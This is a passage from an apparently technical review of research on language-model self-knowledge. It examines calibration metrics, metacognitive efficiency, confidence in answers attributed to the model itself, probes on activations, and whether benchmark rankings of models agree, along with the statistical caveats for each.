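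Even these small values can come from differences in overall ability. If B gets every question wrong and always says no, subtracting B's zeros changes nothing, so pairwise calibration measures how well A's confidence tracks A's correctness. A could do well on that by judging how hard the questions look. Moran and Whiting therefore compared only models with similar accuracy, on questions that some models got right and others got wrong. Pairwise calibration then fell to about zero on every benchmark except competition mathematics.

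They also asked representative models for the same judgement 20 times and compared each model's share of yeses with the share of all models that had said yes. The consensus predicted the model's correctness better in six of seven cases. For Claude 3 Haiku on general knowledge, the AUROC was 0.750 for the consensus and 0.622 for the model itself. The comparison gives the consensus an advantage, because averaging over different models cancels out individual errors that a single model mostly repeats when asked 20 times.

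A basic text-only control gives a more favourable result for the models. On general knowledge, a classifier using features such as the question's length had AUROCs of 0.50 and 0.54, compared with 0.73 for GPT-4o's own judgements and 0.62 for Claude 3 Haiku's. Those two models were responding to more than length and simple features of the wording, though other models may have responded to the same things.

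### Why mathematics looked like an exception

On competition mathematics, the more confident model in a pair tended to do better, even when the two had similar accuracy. Moran and Whiting split the pairs according to whether each model had been trained to reason at length. The effect was concentrated in pairs where only one model had this training, with a median tau of 0.129. There was no significant effect in pairs where both models or neither had it.

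The models' explanations showed that reasoning models, when asked whether they could solve a problem, often solved it first and based their judgement on the attempt. Moran and Whiting identified these attempts by looking for at least three of five signs, including numbered steps, calculation terms and a length of more than 120 words. The comparison was therefore between a model that had worked through the problem and one that had only read it.

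Moran and Whiting wanted to measure something other than the ability to check your work, although checking is a good way to find out whether you can solve a problem. The difference matters for software that uses confidence to choose a model for each question, because a forecast saves little if it takes as much computation as answering.

It is less clear why pairs of reasoning models showed no effect. If both models attempt the problem, each attempt should reveal something about that model's own chances of solving it. Nearly all the models were overconfident on this benchmark, so the reasoning models may usually have mistaken their failed attempts for successful ones.

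### Coarse judgements and shared abilities

A single yes or no is a crude measure. A model that is 95% sure and one that is 55% sure may both say yes, so their difference in confidence disappears. Subtracting one model's confidence from another's also makes noise a bigger problem. If both measures have reliability r and correlate with each other at s, the reliability of their difference is

(r − s)/(1 − s).

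With r = 0.70 and s = 0.50, it is only 0.40. Knowledge specific to one model could therefore exist but barely show up in pairwise calibration.

Moran and Whiting partly answer this objection. They kept each model's judgements attached to its own results but paired model A's record on one question with model B's record on another, chosen at random. The same yes/no judgements then produced clearly higher pairwise calibration than in the real data, except on competition mathematics. So the judgements contain information about correctness that this method can detect, but most of it is shared between models.

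Shuffling also removes any real overlap in what the models can do, and that overlap is large. A single factor accounted for about 68% of the variance in performance on general knowledge. If two models learned from similar text and fail on the same questions, both could judge themselves accurately and still have nearly identical confidence. This objection is weaker for the comparison of similarly accurate models, because it used questions on which models' results differed.

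The study is good evidence that these yes/no forecasts contain little knowledge specific to each model, but weaker evidence that the models lack such knowledge. A fairer test would average graded confidence over several wordings and report the reliability of the resulting measure.

### Being right often and knowing when you are right

Signal detection theory provides another way to separate ability from self-knowledge. Psychologists developed it to study tasks such as hearing a faint tone in noise. They call the ability to tell tone from noise type 1 sensitivity, and the ability to tell one's own right answers from wrong ones type 2 sensitivity. The AUROC of a confidence score measures type 2 sensitivity.

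When a task has two possible responses, psychologists can calculate metacognitive efficiency, which is meta-d′ divided by d′. Meta-d′ is the type 1 sensitivity that an ideal observer would need to produce the person's confidence ratings, and d′ is the person's actual sensitivity. Open questions don't have two fixed responses. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, points out that if researchers force them into this form, both numbers come from the same table of confidence and correctness, so the ratio will be close to 1 regardless of how well the model's confidence tracks its correctness.

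Cacioli instead defines efficiency as

information that confidence gives about correctness / total uncertainty about correctness.

Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right. It gets 45 right out of the 50 it answers with high confidence, and 25 right out of the 50 it answers with low confidence. The uncertainty about whether an answer is right is 0.88 bits, and knowing the model's confidence reduces it to 0.73 bits on average. The efficiency is the reduction divided by the original uncertainty, 0.15/0.88, or 0.17. A model that is right 90% of the time but equally confident in every answer has an efficiency of zero.

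The study covers four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and 224,000 answers to factual questions, and it uses token probability to measure confidence. On trivia questions, efficiency ranged from 0.15 for Gemma 2 to 0.30 for the version of Llama 3 without assistant training. Gemma was the most accurate of the four models, at 62.7%, and this version of Llama was the least accurate, at 47.8%. Keeping only the more confident half of each model's answers raised accuracy by 17 percentage points for Gemma and 26 for Llama.

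An earlier version of the paper reported that less accurate models were consistently more efficient, but Cacioli withdrew this claim in July 2026. The automatic grader had often marked correct answers wrong when they were part of a longer sentence, which understated Mistral's accuracy by 13 points. After the correction, accuracy and efficiency had a rank correlation of −0.80 on trivia and zero on a second dataset. With only four models, neither figure is strong evidence about models in general. A survey by Liu and colleagues still cites efficiency results from before the correction.

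High efficiency doesn't show that confidence is about the model, so the researcher still needs the other controls to find out where the information comes from.

### Attributing the same answer to someone else

This control keeps the question and the answer the same and changes only who appears to have given the answer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* tested six open models on multiple-choice exam questions. Each option appeared either as the model's own reply or in the user's message, and the model then judged it. The study also ran the test on GPT-5.2. The table shows how many percentage points higher confidence was when the answer appeared to be the model's own:

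| Method | Six open models | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 16 | 8 |
| Stated percentage | 18 | 11 |
| Verbal label | 27 | 22 |

Only one of the four options can be right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. Depending on the method, the average total was 198% to 315% when the answers were presented as the model's own and 135% to 243% when they were presented as the user's.

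Totals above 100% don't prove that the models were inconsistent, because each judgement came from a separate conversation with different evidence. A model that knew only that it is right 70% of the time could reasonably give 70% to each of four answers it seemed to have chosen, for a total of 280%. But these models could also read the question, and the extra confidence made their scores less accurate. Calibration error was higher by 0.10 to 0.26 on average when the answers appeared to be their own.

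The label can also distort agreement between methods, because it doesn't raise every score equally. The model gave some wrong answers almost no confidence when they came from the user but up to 60% when they appeared to be its own. Two methods that both present answers as the model's own could agree partly because they share this bias. The paper recommends presenting the answer as the user's when asking for confidence.

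Telling a model that it wrote a counterargument can also make it more likely to abandon its answer. In *Who Flips?* (2026), this raised the abandonment rate by an average of 7.1 points across seven models. Text seems to influence models more when they are told they wrote it, whether it supports or opposes their answer.

A related experiment by Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, is harder to interpret. Gemma 3 12B changed its answers about the latitude of cities 13.1% of the time when it could see its first answer and 32.5% of the time when it couldn't. Some of that difference may come from seeing any answer, rather than from believing the answer was its own.

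### What would count as knowledge specific to one model

The most informative questions are those that only one of two similarly accurate models, A and B, gets right. If a measure is about A rather than the question, A's score should predict A's results on these questions better than B's score does, and better than an outsider trained on A's record does. A's score should still improve the prediction when the researcher also uses the question's text and average difficulty. Every comparison should attribute the answer to the same source. To test whether A knows its chances without trying, the researcher must also record the score before A solves the problem. These requirements are stricter than those in the tests of privileged access in self-prediction, which mostly compared a model with an outsider over all questions.

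Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, come closest to this test. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either that model's activations or another model's on the same question. Across all questions, the model's own activations gave little or no advantage. But any two of the three main models, which have 7 to 9 billion parameters, were both right or both wrong on 75% to 80% of questions. A probe using another model's activations could therefore do well by detecting whether that other model would succeed.

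On factual questions where the two models' results differed, the model's own activations gave better predictions than the other model's in all nine combinations of model and dataset. This advantage was absent in the early layers and grew in later ones, which would make sense if it came from recalling facts that only one of the models had learned. In mathematics, the other model's activations worked about as well or better.

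The factual advantage is small. When Ashuach and colleagues added a fourth model with 32 billion parameters, the gain in AUROC on trivia was between 0.015 and 0.034, averaged over layers. Their figures imply that the probe on Gemma 2's own activations scored about 0.53, against 0.50 for the best outside probe. The probe on Llama 3.1's own activations scored about 0.50, which is chance.

The test also puts the outside probe at a disadvantage. When exactly one of the two models is right, anything this probe has learned about the other model's success makes its predictions worse. A gap between the probes could therefore appear even if the model's own probe had no useful information, so the model's own probe must also beat chance. Gemma's does, reaching about 0.56 at its best layer.

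Even if the probe clearly did better, that wouldn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects when it states its confidence or decides whether to bet. Researchers could test this by repeating the comparison on the same disputed questions, using stated confidence, sampling agreement and bets in place of the probe's scores.

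## Whether the measures rank models in the same order

Benchmarks of self-awareness usually score models and rank them. The comparisons so far were mostly between questions within one model. They don't settle whether such a ranking is sound, because two methods can agree closely about a model's individual answers and still rank models in opposite orders.

Suppose three models each answer 100 questions and get 96 right. For every answer, we record whether the model states high or low confidence and whether it accepts a bet. In each model, both methods cast doubt on the same ten right answers. They differ only in how many of the four wrong answers they catch:

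| Model | Caught by stated confidence | AUROC | Caught by bets | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.45 |
| B | 2 | 0.70 | the same 2 | 0.70 |
| C | 0 | 0.45 | 4 | 0.95 |

The two methods correlate at 0.83 or more within every model, but they rank the models by AUROC in exactly opposite orders because the order depends on four of the 100 questions. Strong models make few mistakes, so this can easily happen on a real benchmark.

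Conversely, two methods can rank models in the same order without agreeing on individual questions. Suppose each method catches two wrong answers in A, one in B and none in C, but the methods never flag the same question. Both rank A first and C last, although their correlation within each model is slightly negative.

### The number of models

A study that ranks models has one data point per model, however many questions it asks. To get a 95% interval for a correlation r across n models, we calculate

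z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)) ± 1.96/√(n − 3)

and convert both ends back to correlations. With 20 models and a correlation of 0.50, the interval runs from 0.07 to 0.77. The two methods might rank models very similarly or have almost nothing in common. With 100 models, it would run from 0.34 to 0.63.

Even these intervals are too narrow if several models come from one developer, because such models share training data and methods. If the 20 models belonged to seven families, and the models within each family behaved identically, the study would have only seven independent data points. The interval would then run from −0.41 to 0.91. Models within a real family do differ, so the true uncertainty is somewhere between that for seven independent models and that for 20.

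### Keeping, withdrawing and betting in 20 models

*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) tested 20 models on 524 questions in six domains: learning, judging one's own knowledge, social reasoning, attention, executive function and deciding when to ask for help. In the first five, the model chooses an answer, then says whether to keep or withdraw it and whether to bet that it is correct. The bet has no stated payoffs, so it doesn't define how confident the model should be before betting. The sample questions put the keep-or-withdraw and betting questions side by side, which makes it easy for a model to give matching replies. In the help-seeking domain, the model first chooses whether to answer directly, take a hint for half credit or decline for quarter credit.

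The main score is the share of wrong answers a model withdraws minus the share of right answers it withdraws. Cacioli used it to describe three profiles. Five models, four of them Gemini models, kept at least 95% of their answers, right or wrong. DeepSeek-R1 withdrew nearly everything. Eight models were selective, with an average score of at least 15 percentage points. These cutoffs are conventions, and moving them by five points reclassifies nine or ten of the 20 models. A model's score also depends heavily on the domain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average score, at 39 points, but its scores ranged from 8 points on learning to 93 on executive function.

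The paper reports a correlation of 0.16 between accuracy and this score. It also describes the two rankings as largely inverted, but that would make the correlation strongly negative. Some models do rank very differently on the two measures. For example, GLM-5 came first on accuracy and ninth on the score, while Claude Haiku 4.5 came 13th on accuracy and second on the score.

The battery's claim to convergent validity depends on this inversion, which Cacioli's study of token probabilities also originally reported. The battery paper argues that a pattern found with different methods, models and questions probably isn't a product of the method. But Campbell and Fiske's test requires both methods to measure the same subjects, and the two studies have no model in common. The shared pattern therefore can't show that the methods would rank any particular set of models alike. Cacioli has also withdrawn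 the token-probability result, which leaves little of the shared pattern.

The battery's data also needed correction. In November 2026, Cacioli reported that about half of the 168 errors recorded in the help-seeking domain were correct answers that a string-matching program had rejected, such as "(1+√5)/2" for the golden ratio. The corrected analysis omits that domain.

Even in the other five domains, the ranking depends on how one summarises the same replies. These two models have almost the same withdrawal difference:

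| Model | Wrong answers withdrawn | Right answers withdrawn | Difference | Correlation between withdrawing and being wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 42 of 87 | 138 of 365 | 10.5 points | 0.08 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 of 30 | 0 of 422 | 10.0 points | 0.31 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro ranks third of the 20 models by the correlation, and GPT-5.4 nano ranks 16th. Gemini withdrew only 3 of its 30 wrong answers and none of its right ones, and the original paper had put it in the group that keeps everything. GPT-5.4 nano withdrew nearly half of its wrong answers but also more than a third of its right ones. Which model did better depends on how bad it is to keep a wrong answer compared with withdrawing a right one. Part of the difference is how readily each model withdraws answers. Similarly, Moran and Whiting found that models differ mainly in how readily they say they can answer a factual question.

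### Stated confidence in 33 models

A better test of convergence compares the battery with another method in the same models. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) collected stated confidence from 33 models, including all 20 from the battery, on up to 1,500 questions each. The questions come from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge.

Across the 20 shared models, the AUROC from the battery's two requests and the AUROC of stated confidence had a rank correlation of 0.00. DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the reasoning version of Qwen 80B gave uninformative or unusable replies about withdrawing, but their stated confidence had AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.77. For three Gemma 3 models, withdrawals tracked mistakes, but stated confidence had AUROCs of only 0.50 to 0.57.

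With 20 models, a correlation of zero has a confidence interval of roughly −0.44 to 0.44, so a moderate relation is still possible. Measurement noise probably doesn't explain all of the disagreement. The atlas ranking had a correlation of 0.87 between random halves of the questions, and the battery's reliability was about 0.68 before the correction, so the two could correlate at up to about 0.77. But the battery and the atlas also use different questions, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from the method and how much from the subject matter.

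Even when a ranking is reliable overall, one model's position in it can be unreliable. When Cacioli reran GLM-5 three months later on the same 598 questions, 98.5% of its answers got the same grade, but its AUROC rose from 0.697 to 0.759. That would have moved it past seven other models.

The atlas also measures how informative models' confidence is in each subject. Averaged over the models, AUROC was 0.750 on applied and professional subjects such as law and medicine, 0.662 on natural science and 0.655 on formal reasoning. The applied subjects scored clearly higher than every group except factual recall, and the differences among the other groups could be chance. Individual models' profiles were unreliable, as the pattern across subjects in one half of a model's questions typically correlated at only 0.16 with the pattern in the other half. The averages are good evidence that confidence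 is less informative in some subjects, but the results don't support choosing a model for legal work based on its score on the legal questions.

AUROC can also rise for reasons unrelated to self-knowledge. It rose from 0.565 in Gemma 3 27B to 0.771 in Gemma 4 31B, mostly because the newer model made fewer confident mistakes rather than because it recognised them better. The newer model correctly answered 83% of the questions that the older one had got wrong with at least 70% confidence. On the rest, its confidence was less than three points lower than the older model's.

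Between Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, AUROC rose from 0.708 to 0.798. Cacioli interprets this as better monitoring because confidence in the remaining mistakes fell by 7.9 points. But confidence also fell by 7.8 points on the questions that Opus 4.1 got wrong and Opus 4.5 got right. Opus 4.5's confidence may have become a better indicator of which questions are hard without becoming a better indicator of which of its answers to them are wrong.

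### Combining several tasks into one score

Oliveira (2026), in *The Metacognitive Probe*, combined several tasks into a composite score for each of eight models. Two of the tasks involve finding errors in arguments and in worked solutions, and don't require the model to state its confidence. The average of the four tasks Oliveira uses for comparisons had a rank correlation of 0.64 with MMLU scores, but the interval runs from −0.11 to 0.93. Oliveira's claims are more cautious than the battery paper's and don't include external validity for the composite.

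Even a clearer correlation with MMLU wouldn't have validated the score, because MMLU measures what a model knows about the world, and a score that followed it closely might be measuring general ability. The order of the top two models is also uncertain, since using an earlier version of one task puts Claude Opus 4.6 ahead of Sonnet 4.6.

The separate scores are more useful than an average. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 88 out of 100, the highest score, on a task that correlates confidence with correctness, and 41, the lowest, on a task that penalises confidence that is wrong or hardly varies. Its average of about 70 doesn't show the low score. The tasks use different formulas, however, so the 47-point gap isn't a distance on one scale, and without the penalties for unvarying confidence the 41 would be 60. Flash stated 100% confidence on 11 of the second task's 12 questions. On one of those 11, it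 correctly named the winners of the 1998 Nobel Prize in Physics, but the grader marked the answer wrong because it included a middle initial.

### Questionnaires about behaviour

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* uses a better design for comparing methods at the model level. Models rated statements about their own behaviour, such as "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for", and a factor analysis grouped the statements into five traits. The study's trait-by-method matrix compares these traits with the Big Five human personality traits, and no correlation was significant after correction for multiple tests. The matrix can't show convergence between methods, because both questionnaires use self-report with the same response scale and they measure different traits.

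The more useful comparison has the same five traits measured by three methods. The models answered 20 everyday prompts, and 151 people and three language models acting as judges rated the replies. These are the correlations across the 25 models:

| Trait | Self-report and people | Self-report and judges | People and judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
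| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |

People and judges agreed moderately, so the ratings reflected real differences between models. The correlation between self-reports and people's ratings averaged only 0.09, even though the self-reports had an internal consistency of at least 0.93 for every trait. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than average, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Correcting for unreliability raises the correlation for verbosity to 0.71 and leaves those for the other four traits between −0.18 and 0.26. The verbosity estimate is very uncertain, since its interval before correction runs from −0.18 to 0.70. Reliably detecting a true correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models.

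Checking the questionnaire only against the judges would have suggested that it worked for responsiveness. Their agreement may be a method effect, caused by language models sharing an idea of what a helpful assistant sounds like. The format of the questions also mattered. Rating statements and choosing between possible responses to a scenario ranked the models in unrelated orders, with an average correlation of −0.07.

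Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, argue that self-reports can predict behaviour if the questions are specific enough. They were following up their own group's earlier finding that Big Five scores don't predict what models do. They asked 11 models about a particular behaviour, such as how carefully they intended to play a card game, and then tested it. These are the average correlations:

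| Behaviour | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 |

Big Five scores barely predicted behavior even in the same conversation, with correlations of 0.07 or below. For sycophancy, the agreement depended on the model having its earlier answers in context. With the tasks pooled, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation across separate conversations. A fourth task, on implicit bias, had a negative correlation in both settings, so models that expressed a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes tended to produce more of them.

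These results don't contradict the 25-model study. Kocielnik and colleagues correlated self-report with behaviour within each model, across about 54 combinations of settings and prompts. A model could behave more cautiously whenever it describes itself as more cautious, even if its average self-description doesn't predict how cautious it is compared with other models.

Most of this has little bearing on whether a model knows its own competence. Questionnaires cover general tendencies, and a model that calls itself bold may be right or wrong about any particular answer. Stated confidence concerns a single answer that a researcher can grade, and in the atlas it separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well for many models. The closest link is the honesty task in Kocielnik's study, which compares a model's attitude to calibrated confidence with the confidence it then gives. The agreement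 held when the two were measured in separate conversations, though the researchers call this provisional because the design didn't allow one of their main checks.

### What to report before ranking models

A benchmark should publish a separate score for each method and subject, along with the counts used to calculate it. A developer can learn more from the counts for GPT-5.4 nano and Gemini 2.5 Pro than from their nearly equal withdrawal differences.

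Each score also needs an estimate of its reliability across models, from repeated runs as well as split halves, because GLM-5 moved several places in the ranking when the same questions were run again. Confidence intervals for a model's score should come from resampling the questions, and those for a correlation between scores from resampling whole model families. If the order of two models often changes when the questions are resampled, the benchmark should report a tie.

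Finally, the comparison must control for accuracy. Liu and colleagues note that even AUROC depends partly on how well the model does the task. Smolin and Wilder found that stated beliefs predict decisions better in more capable models, so in a sample of very weak and very strong models, two methods could seem to agree about self-knowledge when both mainly reflect capability.

A partial correlation removes the part that accuracy accounts for:

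partial r = (r₁₂ − r₁ₐr₂ₐ) / √((1 − r₁ₐ²)(1 − r₂ₐ²)),

where r₁₂ is the correlation between the two methods' scores, and r₁ₐ and r₂ₐ are their correlations with accuracy. If the methods correlate at 0.50 and each correlates at 0.60 with accuracy, the partial correlation is 0.14/0.64, or 0.22. With 20 models, its interval runs from −0.26 to 0.61, so the study couldn't show that the methods agree about anything except which models are more accurate.
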